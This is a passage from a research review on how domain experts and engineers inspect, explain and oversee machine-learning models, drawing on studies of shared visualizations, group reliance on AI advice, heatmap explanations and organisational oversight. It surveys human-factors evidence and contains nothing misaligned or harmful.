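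The main outcomes would be how quickly staff noticed real faults, whether the lender acted on their warnings, and how many applicants it wrongly refused or approved. To estimate wrong refusals, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse and see how many repaid. A fault reported by one branch might lead the lender to fix the model everywhere, which would help the comparison group too. The researchers would need to record which branch reported the fault and when, or give the two groups separate copies of the model. A tool that did well with planted faults might still make no difference here, for example if officers stopped opening it after a month or had no authority to act on what they found.

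## What happens when a domain expert and an engineer inspect a model together?

Researchers have rarely watched a domain expert and an engineer examine the same model. *Is It My Turn?* (Benk, Weibel and colleagues, 2022) came close, using a scenario much like the bank's. Pairs of people, one playing a risk officer and the other an ML engineer, were asked to work out what was wrong with a credit model that refused older customers. They wore augmented-reality headsets that showed a three-dimensional chart floating above a table. Subramonyam and Hullman found no test of joint use in the papers they read, so even a small one is useful.

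### Nine pairs and a biased model

The nine "risk officers" were industry professionals taking a course on machine learning for executives. Five had management roles, three worked in business or product engineering, and one was a technical architect. The nine "engineers" were university students who had taken courses in marketing or business analytics. The participants therefore matched their roles only loosely, and Benk and colleagues call them proxies. All of them had at least a basic knowledge of machine learning, which a real risk officer may not have.

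The chart showed each customer as a sphere, coloured by the model's prediction. Participants could tap a sphere in the air to read the customer's details, or change what each axis measured. They could also move a customer along an axis, for example to a lower age, to see whether the decision changed, in effect making a counterfactual explanation by hand. At the shared table, both people saw the same chart and either could change it at any time.

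Each pair did five tasks in 30 to 60 minutes, following emails from invented managers.

| Task | What the participants did | Questions afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Explored the bank's current model separately, without talking | None |
| 2 | Explored it together and looked for problems | Answered jointly |
| 3 | Trained a generalised linear model, a simple kind that gives each input one weight | None |
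| 4 | Checked how the new model's accuracy and types of error changed as they moved the cut-off for refusing a loan | Answered separately |
| 5 | Trained a neural network and used counterfactuals to answer questions, such as the oldest age at which a certain customer would get a loan | Answered separately |

In the third task, each person's manager had sent different requirements for the model, so the two had to talk to get the model right. Their success is weak evidence of their skill, because the software would train a model only if they chose the correct settings.

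### Pair analytics

To study how the pairs worked, the researchers adapted pair analytics, a method that Arias-Hernández and colleagues introduced in 2011. Someone who knows the subject and someone who knows the visualization software solve a problem together while researchers record them. Researchers more often ask one person to think aloud, but this can change how the person thinks. Two people working on a problem have to explain themselves to each other anyway, so researchers can follow their reasoning without interrupting.

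Two researchers independently labelled the video and sound recordings, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used three groups of labels:

- **Coordinating attention**, such as pointing at a sphere or saying "there".
- **Pauses in joint work**, such as a silence in which each person tries something alone.
- **Navigating the work**, which covers starting or ending an activity ("Okay, let's move to the next task") and keeping the current one going ("Mhm").

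The last group shows who is leading. Its two labels come from pair programming, in which two programmers share a computer. The navigator decides what to do next, and the driver operates the computer. These labels describe how people coordinate but not whether they reach the right answer, so the study also used the questionnaires.

### Who steered and who operated

The professional was usually the navigator and the student the driver. In one session the student did both jobs, and in another the two kept switching roles. The student spent about twice as long handling the chart alone as the professional did.

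| Activity at the shared chart | Average time per session |
| --- | --- |
| Student handling the chart | 10.0 minutes |
| Professional handling the chart | 4.6 minutes |
| Both handling it at once | 3.5 minutes |
| Both looking and talking, with nobody handling it | 15.5 minutes |

The pairs spent about 45% of the time looking and talking, and only about 10% handling the chart at the same time. They took turns, handing over control about eight times per session. The professionals took over more often than the students (5.1 times against 2.8) but kept control for shorter periods. In five of the nine sessions, people asked permission before touching the chart, although the system didn't require it.

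It was often a bad sign when both people handled the chart at once. Pairs who got stuck on the task or the controls tended to start trying things simultaneously, without talking. In two sessions, the pair was silent for around 90% of the time that both people were handling the chart. If designers let two people edit a view at once, pairs may therefore use that feature mainly when their collaboration has broken down.

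The participants also checked about nine times per session that they were both seeing the same thing, with questions like "Do you also have age on the z-axis?" They asked even though the researchers had told them that the chart was synchronised, and the checks often interrupted their work. The headsets may explain some of this, since two people at an ordinary monitor can see that there is only one picture. People on a video call might have the same doubts as the pairs in the study. Pointing helped, and on average a pair pointed 23 times per session and used words such as "here" or "there" another 28 times.

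Pairs with less clear roles did worse on the questions, and Benk and colleagues conclude that a clear division of roles makes pairs more effective. This is plausible but hard to establish from nine pairs. The pairs that knew least about machine learning also did worst, and people who don't understand a task will struggle to divide it up, so confusion about the task could have caused both the unclear roles and the low scores.

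### What each person understood

When participants answered separately, each group had its strengths.

| Question | Professionals correct | Students correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the pattern in the data? | 89% | 56% |
| Which type of error is the linear model less likely to make? | 44% | 56% |
| What is the purpose of counterfactual explanations? | 44% | 67% |

This looks like the division of knowledge that shared views are supposed to exploit. The professionals were better at noticing that the model refused older customers, and the students knew more about the method. But each group had only nine people, so 89% against 56% means eight people against five. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time. The gap on counterfactuals, six people against four, is even weaker evidence of a difference.

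In the questions they answered jointly after the second task, all nine pairs identified the pattern. The paper reports a score of 90% both for identifying the type of model and for deciding whether to keep it. Nine pairs can't score exactly 90% on one question, since eight out of nine is 89%, so the figure may be loosely rounded or combine several questions. The safest reading is that nearly every pair was right.

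A joint answer can hide that only one person understands it. All nine pairs found the pattern together, but when participants later answered a question about a pattern on their own, four of the nine students got it wrong. The two questions may not have been identical, so this doesn't prove that the students had agreed to something they didn't understand. At the bank, if the officer spots the problem with pensioners and the engineer merely agrees, the engineer may reintroduce the problem when retraining the model.

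One conversation in the paper shows how hard it is to tell agreement from understanding. The student began by saying the answer was "quite clear". The professional objected that the model seemed to refuse people just for being old, and that its documentation didn't explain why. The student agreed, mostly with "yeah" and "that's true", and they decided to replace the model. Benk and colleagues present this as a successful collaboration, and the professional's argument was good, but a student who was deferring to an experienced manager would have sounded much the same.

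Both groups were also too confident. The replacement model was no more accurate than the original, but professionals rated their confidence that it performed better at an average of 5.4 out of 7, and students at 4.8. Both groups also overextended counterfactuals, which are valid only for a single case. If one customer would get a loan at 45 but not at 50, another with more savings might still get one at 60. Participants nevertheless trusted counterfactuals as explanations of the whole model (5.2 for professionals and 4.7 for students) nearly as much as for single cases (5.7 and 5.4). The professionals were more confident on every measure, even though fewer of them could say what counterfactuals were for.

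Nobody in the study worked alone or used an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether talking helped the pairs find the bias, whether it made them more or less overconfident, or whether the floating chart was better than a flat one. Participants gave the headset system a middling usability score of 59.8 out of 100, and only a third of the students liked the air-tapping. Later research on such systems has not answered these questions. Nafis, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Collaborative Immersive Visualization & Analytics for High-Dimensional Scientific Data* that most evaluations are still short and focus on prototypes.

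### Do groups catch more of a model's mistakes?

Experiments have tested whether discussion helps by giving AI advice both to groups and to people working alone. This work is fairly new, and Salimzadeh and Gadiraju point out in *When in Doubt!* that researchers still have a limited understanding of how groups work with AI. The experiments also mostly leave out interactive charts, so they test the effect of working with other people, not of sharing a view of the model.

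In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a program that several American states have used for this purpose. Of the participants, 93 decided alone, and the rest formed 92 groups of two or three who decided by text chat and had to agree before moving on. COMPAS was right about only 56.7% of the defendants in the pool, so participants had many errors to catch.

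| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Accepted the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in correct decisions was small enough to be chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they wasted less good advice and accepted more bad advice. These two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right only slightly more than half the time. If *a* is the share of cases where the AI is right, *u* the share of its correct advice that people reject, and *o* the share of its wrong advice that they accept, then

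share of correct decisions = *a* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, individuals would make 61% of decisions correctly and groups 72%. But individuals would catch about five of every ten AI mistakes, and groups only three. With these rates of acceptance, groups make more correct decisions than individuals whenever the AI is right in more than about 54% of cases, but they catch fewer of its mistakes however accurate it is. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that a committee was supervising the model well.

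Some possible reasons appear in the chat logs. Every chat opened with the AI's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Others used it to settle arguments. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Someone deciding alone can't deadlock this way, and requiring everyone to agree makes a deadlock more likely.

Groups did have some advantages. Groups that correctly rejected bad advice were slightly more confident than individuals who did (4.09 against 3.81 out of 5), which might make them more willing to defend an override. Groups were also almost equally accurate for black and white defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for black defendants. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on two other main measures of fairness. Groups also did not understand the AI significantly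 better, judging by how well they ranked the inputs that influenced its predictions.

The assignment to groups wasn't perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been meant for a group but couldn't form one. More importantly for the bank, the members of each group all saw the same profile, and none was chosen for special knowledge. An officer who knows how the bank records pensions can tell the engineer something new, whereas these participants could only offer each other different opinions of the same facts. Groups whose members differed more in how strongly they associated race or a more serious charge with reoffending relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate. Mixing people with different outlooks may therefore reduce deference to a model without helping anyone tell when it is wrong.

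### When groups rely on AI less

A more recent experiment had the opposite result on reliance. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to six groups of four. The researchers scripted a simulated chatbot to answer 13 puzzles correctly, including the first nine, so that people would trust it before it began making mistakes. AI advice helped both individuals and groups, but the groups seemed to rely on it less. Discussion with other people improved performance the most, and groups outperformed even individuals who had AI support.

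With only six groups, the disagreement between the two experiments may not mean much. The experiments also differed in two ways that might explain it. In a logic puzzle, someone who sees the answer can usually prove it to the others, but nobody can prove that a particular defendant will reoffend. The students also had a minute to answer each puzzle alone before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they brought their own answers to the discussion, while many of the online groups started from the AI's.

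*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied question-answering teams with two AI advisers, and its results also suggest that people who have their own answer are hard to mislead. When a team's first answer was correct, bad advice changed it only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. When a team was wrong and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. The study did not compare teams with individuals, but its findings suggest caution when two models, or a model and its explanation, seem to confirm each other, since they may share the same fault.

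The strongest evidence about teams using a model at work comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in one county. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports to investigate. In a typical meeting, one member looks things up while another types notes into a shared document. For randomly chosen families, the team could also see a risk score from 1 to 20, similar to the one in the Sibyl study. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams didn't investigate more families overall.

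The workers sometimes overrode the score. Among children who had the top score of 20 but whom the team decided not to investigate, those whose team hadn't seen the score later suffered much more harm than average, while those whose team had seen it suffered only slightly more. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that the teams had good reasons for overriding the score. The Sibyl study had no way to check whether they did.

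Grimon and Mills suggest that knowing what the score left out helped the workers. The score used only the family's past records, so the team knew they had to judge the current allegation themselves. Notes from their discussions indicate that the score drew their attention to information it didn't contain, such as recent changes in the family. Like the bank officer, and unlike the people judging defendants online, they had relevant facts that the model lacked.

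The trial can't show that deciding as a team made the difference, because state law required teams and no one worked alone. Grimon and Mills compared teams of different sizes, but the county hadn't assigned those sizes at random. The score seemed to improve fairness more in larger teams on some measures, with no clear difference in how well they protected children. No engineer sat in these meetings, so the trial covers experts using a model's output together, not experts and engineers looking for its faults.

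### Whose opinion counts

Even if an officer and an engineer each know something important, one of them may not be heard. In the augmented-reality study, the person with more work experience was usually the navigator, who chose what to do next, and the person with more technical training was usually the driver, who operated the chart. The navigator decides which questions the pair asks, while the driver has the most control over what both of them see. Benk and colleagues didn't measure whose opinion prevailed when the two disagreed, and they acknowledge that the roles they assigned may have biased how people behaved.

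People's expertise affects what they contribute. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed product ideas either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Some had generative AI to help. Among those without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. Both groups' proposals were more balanced when they had AI, and individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

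That result may not justify a bank giving the engineer a chatbot instead of a risk officer, because inspecting a model is a different job from inventing a product. The AI in this experiment mainly improved people's ideas, not their choice among them, and their own judgement remained useful for choosing. It can also be an advantage that the officer and the engineer notice different things when looking for faults. An assistant that makes their views more alike could remove the reason for involving both.

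Low rank can keep people from speaking up, whatever they know. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". They gave the juniors reasons to prefer a riskier option and told them the seniors would decide their bonus. About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. The seniors were also the majority, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of being outnumbered. In many companies the two go together, for instance when one risk officer attends a meeting with several engineers and their manager.

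Lee and colleagues tried two ways of helping the junior. In some groups, a chatbot regularly raised objections to the majority's view, which made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. In others, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. This got juniors to participate more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied than before. An anonymous comment box on a shared model view might have similar problems, although nobody has tested one. The experiment's tasks, such as choosing whom to promote, had no correct answer, so the results don't show whether groups made worse decisions when they overruled the junior.

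## Do visual explanations help experts catch a model's mistakes?

In the experiment on predicting reoffending, groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Showing a single person an explanation can have the same effect. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, but almost always with people working alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about teams.

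### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the bank's risk officer reviews 100 past loan applications, each with the model's prediction of whether the applicant will repay. The model is right on 80. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right one. The table compares three invented situations, in which the officer sees the prediction alone, with a view that helps to check it, or with a view that merely makes it more convincing.

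| | Prediction alone | Checking view | Persuasive view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 | 79 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81 | 84 | 84 |

Both views raise accuracy by three points. With the checking view, the officer catches 12 of the model's errors instead of 5, but also rejects four more correct predictions. With the persuasive view, the officer catches no more errors than before, and accuracy rises only because the officer rejects fewer correct predictions. A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the two views. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem for human-AI teams in general.

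Over-reliance, or accepting a wrong output, occurs in 75% of the model's errors when the officer sees the prediction alone and in 40% with the checking view. Under-reliance, or rejecting a correct output, rises from 5% to 10% with the checking view. A study needs to measure both rates, because an officer who rejected every prediction would catch all 20 errors but decide only 20 cases correctly.

How much the difference matters depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If rejecting a right prediction costs the bank 1 unit and accepting a wrong one costs 10, the officer's mistakes cost 154 units with the prediction alone (15 × 10 + 4), 88 with the checking view and 151 with the persuasive one.

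These rates still don't show whether the model changed anyone's mind, since the officer might have reached the same answer alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

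### X-rays and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested in a randomised trial whether such review protects clinicians from a bad model.

In one study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six sets of predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave anyone aged 80 or over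 a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

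The heatmaps revealed the bias, at least to someone who knew how to read them. They highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions, but "this was surprisingly not the case". Clinicians' accuracy fell mainly because they diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have.

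The heatmaps' small advantage with the biased models was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but the heatmaps fell far short of undoing the harm the biased models caused. The clinicians did the task in an online survey, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask.

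### Circuit boards and lung lesions

Heatmaps worked much better in a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 Siemens workers in Switzerland inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. As in the hospital trial, the researchers randomly chose which workers would also get a heatmap, which here marked the suspected defect. They then ran a similar experiment in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

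| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Right outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Right outputs accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. With heatmaps, it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. Neither group took longer to decide.

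The factory result is the best evidence that a visual explanation can help people both accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. But the model's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so a typical worker with heatmaps caught about half an error more than a worker without them, and accepted about ten more correct outputs. Nearly all the extra correct decisions therefore came from workers overruling the model less often when it was right.

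Among the radiologists, the heatmaps worked more like the bank's persuasive view. Accuracy rose, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the model's errors. The model again made only five errors, so the drop was about a third of an error per person and may be due to chance. Only in the factory were experts with heatmaps more likely to overrule wrong predictions, though Senoner and colleagues conclude this about experts in general. The radiologists found about 90% of the X-rays with lesions with or without heatmaps. Their accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, which matters because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for another scan.

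### Why the factory was different

A factory worker can check a heatmap by eye, comparing the marked spot on the board with a picture of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. The task needs so little specialist knowledge that people recruited online, who had never worked at the factory, gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy from the heatmaps, almost as much as the workers' 7.7. A mark on a chest X-ray only shows the radiologist where to look, and the radiologist still has to answer the original question of whether the shadow there is a lesion.

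The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had an even less direct way to check the model. They had to infer from the coloured bones that it was using the wrong evidence, and then disregard its prediction. A heatmap doesn't show which feature of the coloured area influenced the prediction, so even if it had coloured the lungs, the model could have been responding to something irrelevant there.

Some faults wouldn't show in a heatmap. When the factory's model missed a defect, the heatmap presumably marked little or nothing, which might have reassured the worker. At the bank, only a reader who knew its records and understood the input's name could spot the pension fault.

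Time and training probably matter too, though they don't explain the results as well. The factory workers averaged 13.8 years' experience, knew the products, and had 200 boards to get used to the heatmaps. Jabbour's clinicians had six patients, three of them with a biased model. But the radiologists, who averaged 13.5 years in their field and spent about ten seconds on each image, twice as long as the factory workers, still overruled only about half the model's errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

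No experiment here varied all these factors separately, so they remain hypotheses. The models also differed greatly. The factory's model was wrong on 2.5% of the boards, while Jabbour's team built its biased models to mislead. Senoner and colleagues, apparently with Jabbour's trial in mind, suggest that seeing biased explanations may have made participants trust the good ones less. That would help explain why heatmaps added only 1.5 points to accuracy with the standard model.

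### People who think they can read the chart

Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that even data scientists, who work with models every day, misread explanation charts. The bank therefore can't assume that its engineer can always tell the officer what a chart means.

Experts can also misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of medical imaging. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using an AI system's increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and lowered their diagnostic accuracy, but didn't change their trust in it.

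Most studies of understanding rely largely on ratings. Ud Din and colleagues found that 25 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding reported a benefit, typically because clinicians rated the explanations as clear or did well on structured tasks. But a clinician could misread a heatmap, as Jabbour's participants may have done, and still call it clear. The pairs in the augmented-reality study were similarly confident, even though they trusted counterfactuals beyond the single case each one describes.

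Asking doctors what they want also doesn't show whether explanations help them catch mistakes. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report. But across the explanations tested, half the participants trusted false diagnoses.

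A misleading explanation may also do harm after the person stops using the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people identified architectural styles with AI help. Those who saw incorrect explanations later did worse at the task on their own. Participants in such experiments are often not professionals, whose greater knowledge could help them reject incorrect explanations.

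### Newer evidence from professionals

Researchers have tested many more professionals since the early hospital and factory experiments. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

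In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept the AI's wrong advice more often. Two of these studies are also among the five in which explanations improved overall performance. Explanations can therefore raise a clinician's average score and still make the model's errors more dangerous, especially when the model is usually right.

A count like this gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and it mixes very different explanations. It is still better evidence than any single trial. Its biggest weakness is that only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Most were surveys or simulations, in which a doctor faces no consequences for accepting a wrong answer.

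In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 23 of the 34 imaging studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions reported a benefit, but some of that benefit came from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The review gives the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, although the heatmap added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

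Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Explanations helped in two, made matters worse in two, had mixed results in one and had no effect in one. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the researchers' deliberate misclassifications. Both favourable studies used explanations designed to counter over-reliance. One added friction to accepting the advice, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Mishra and colleagues note that adding friction also reduces over-reliance in other experiments, although it makes people work harder.

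An average can hide large differences between people, even when researchers compare explanations directly with predictions alone. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding an explanation, which compared parts of the image with similar ones from the training data, reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction could be due to chance. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model's estimates rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

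Some of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful were generally the ones who had improved. The study is small, and *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of this kind of explanation, found only two studies that had tested it with people.

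*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for written explanations. The researchers gave 101 radiologists 20 cases and gave most of the radiologists advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. The researchers attribute the gain largely to radiologists being better able to judge whether the advice was correct.

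The figures for wrong advice don't support that explanation well. When both the diagnosis and the reasons given for it were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. The step-by-step output was also right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain output, so the radiologists who saw it got better advice. Step-by-step reasoning stayed ahead after a statistical adjustment for this, but its lead was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which every version was equally right or wrong.

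A list of five possible diagnoses did worse on this measure. Radiologists followed its top suggestion 80% of the time when the diagnosis and the reasons were both wrong. Doctors often reason by comparing several diagnoses, so a format that resembles their usual thinking doesn't necessarily help them catch errors.

On current evidence, explanations sometimes help professionals make better decisions, but an organisation shouldn't rely on them to catch a model's mistakes. The 2026 reviews count studies without pooling their effects, so there is no reliable average for the benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which did pool results, as finding that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit beyond that of the prediction alone. The newer studies of professionals give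 little reason to change that conclusion.

### Does experience protect people?

Experience seems to make people harder for an AI to mislead, but studies disagree about how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both with and without the AI.

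The protection was much weaker in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* The 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. On those 12, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% normally. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions came without explanations, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead radiologists even without a convincing visual explanation.

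### From one reader to a team

These experiments tested people alone and mostly used fixed pictures or text, not interactive charts. Kucher, Zohrevandi and Westin (2025), in *Towards Visual Analytics for Explainable AI in Industrial Applications*, found few studies of visual analytics for explaining AI in industry. A shared view could work better than a heatmap because people can search it for evidence that isn't visible at first.

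More charts may make people more confident without giving them better reason to be. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people recruited online to judge used-car prices with AI advice. Some also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. Seeing the two assessments agree made people follow the advice more, even though it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People's decisions didn't change when they saw the assessments disagree. The participants weren't car dealers, but a risk officer could easily make the same mistake with three linked charts that all draw on the same faulty salary column.

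A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each would catch half of a model's wrong outputs, and either can reject an output alone. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters of the wrong outputs. If the same heatmap leads both to accept the same wrong outputs, they still catch only half. If both had to agree before overriding the model, independent reviewers would catch only a quarter. Sharing a visualization makes independent mistakes less likely, so it is probably safer for each reviewer to record a judgement before they look at it together.

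A mixed team could have one advantage over Jabbour's clinicians. The clinicians knew that old bones don't cause pneumonia, but some may not have realised that the colours on the X-ray meant the model was relying on the bones. An engineer who could read the heatmap might have pointed this out, giving the clinician a good reason to reject the prediction. Data scientists misread explanations too, so the benefit would depend on the engineer's skill. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with clinicians paired with either an engineer or another clinician, and counting how many biased predictions each pair rejected.

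## What does overseeing a deployed model require of the interface?

Once a model is in daily use, someone has to notice if it starts making more mistakes and be able to respond. Most published visualization tools are designed for building models and can lack what oversight requires.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, and draws on psychology, philosophy and law as well as computing. Under this definition, oversight is effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a bank, for example, can't prove that its oversight works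 by counting the decisions an officer has looked at.

"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. Even then, their duties may be unclear. In an example of automated hiring, Gaube and colleagues saw a risk that each of two official overseers would leave problems to the other.

They also list conditions for monitoring and intervening successfully. Each could fail at the bank whose credit model refuses pensioners.

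| Condition | How it could fail at the bank |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer has the right information | The officer's screen shows refusals but not applicants' ages |
| The overseer notices it | The rise in refused pensioners is one line among forty charts |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The officer blames a weak economy |
| The overseer is able to act | Only a director can suspend the model |
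| A workable action exists | The bank no longer has enough staff to decide applications by hand |

A better screen could show the ages, make the rise easier to spot, and might help the officer find the cause, but it can't give the officer authority or supply the staff.

### One scan or thousands

Judging a single output differs from watching how a system behaves over time. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate layers of oversight and add another for legal compliance. One of their examples is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head CT scans.

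| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The model's output for this patient | Ignore or override it, or ask for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Restrict or suspend the model, have it retrained, change hospital procedures |
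| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits, reports of harm, patients' legal claims | Order retraining, restrict use or withdraw certification |

A radiologist is the right person to judge one scan, because the decision depends on anatomy, the patient's history and how urgent the case is. But one radiologist sees too few of the model's mistakes to tell whether a cluster of them is chance or a real change. An engineer can find a change in thousands of scores but may not know whether it is dangerous. Averages can also hide clinically important mistakes, which Gaube and colleagues list as one way monitoring dashboards fail. The systemic layer needs both kinds of knowledge, so it seems the most natural place for a shared model view.

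One person can work in two layers. For example, a radiologist can override an output and also report that the same kind of error keeps happening.

### What overseers asked for

Experts who become overseers may slip back into doing the original task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) saw this in four workshops with 12 people who had experience marking students' work. Half were computer-science students and half were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

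Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some said they felt frustrated, bored, tired or useless. Afterwards they thought checking a selection would be better. Some suggested looking at answers with no marks, full marks or unusual content, where they expected the AI to do worse. Participants also suggested looking for students who would fail because the AI had been too strict. One participant who worked this way had a better experience than the rest of the group.

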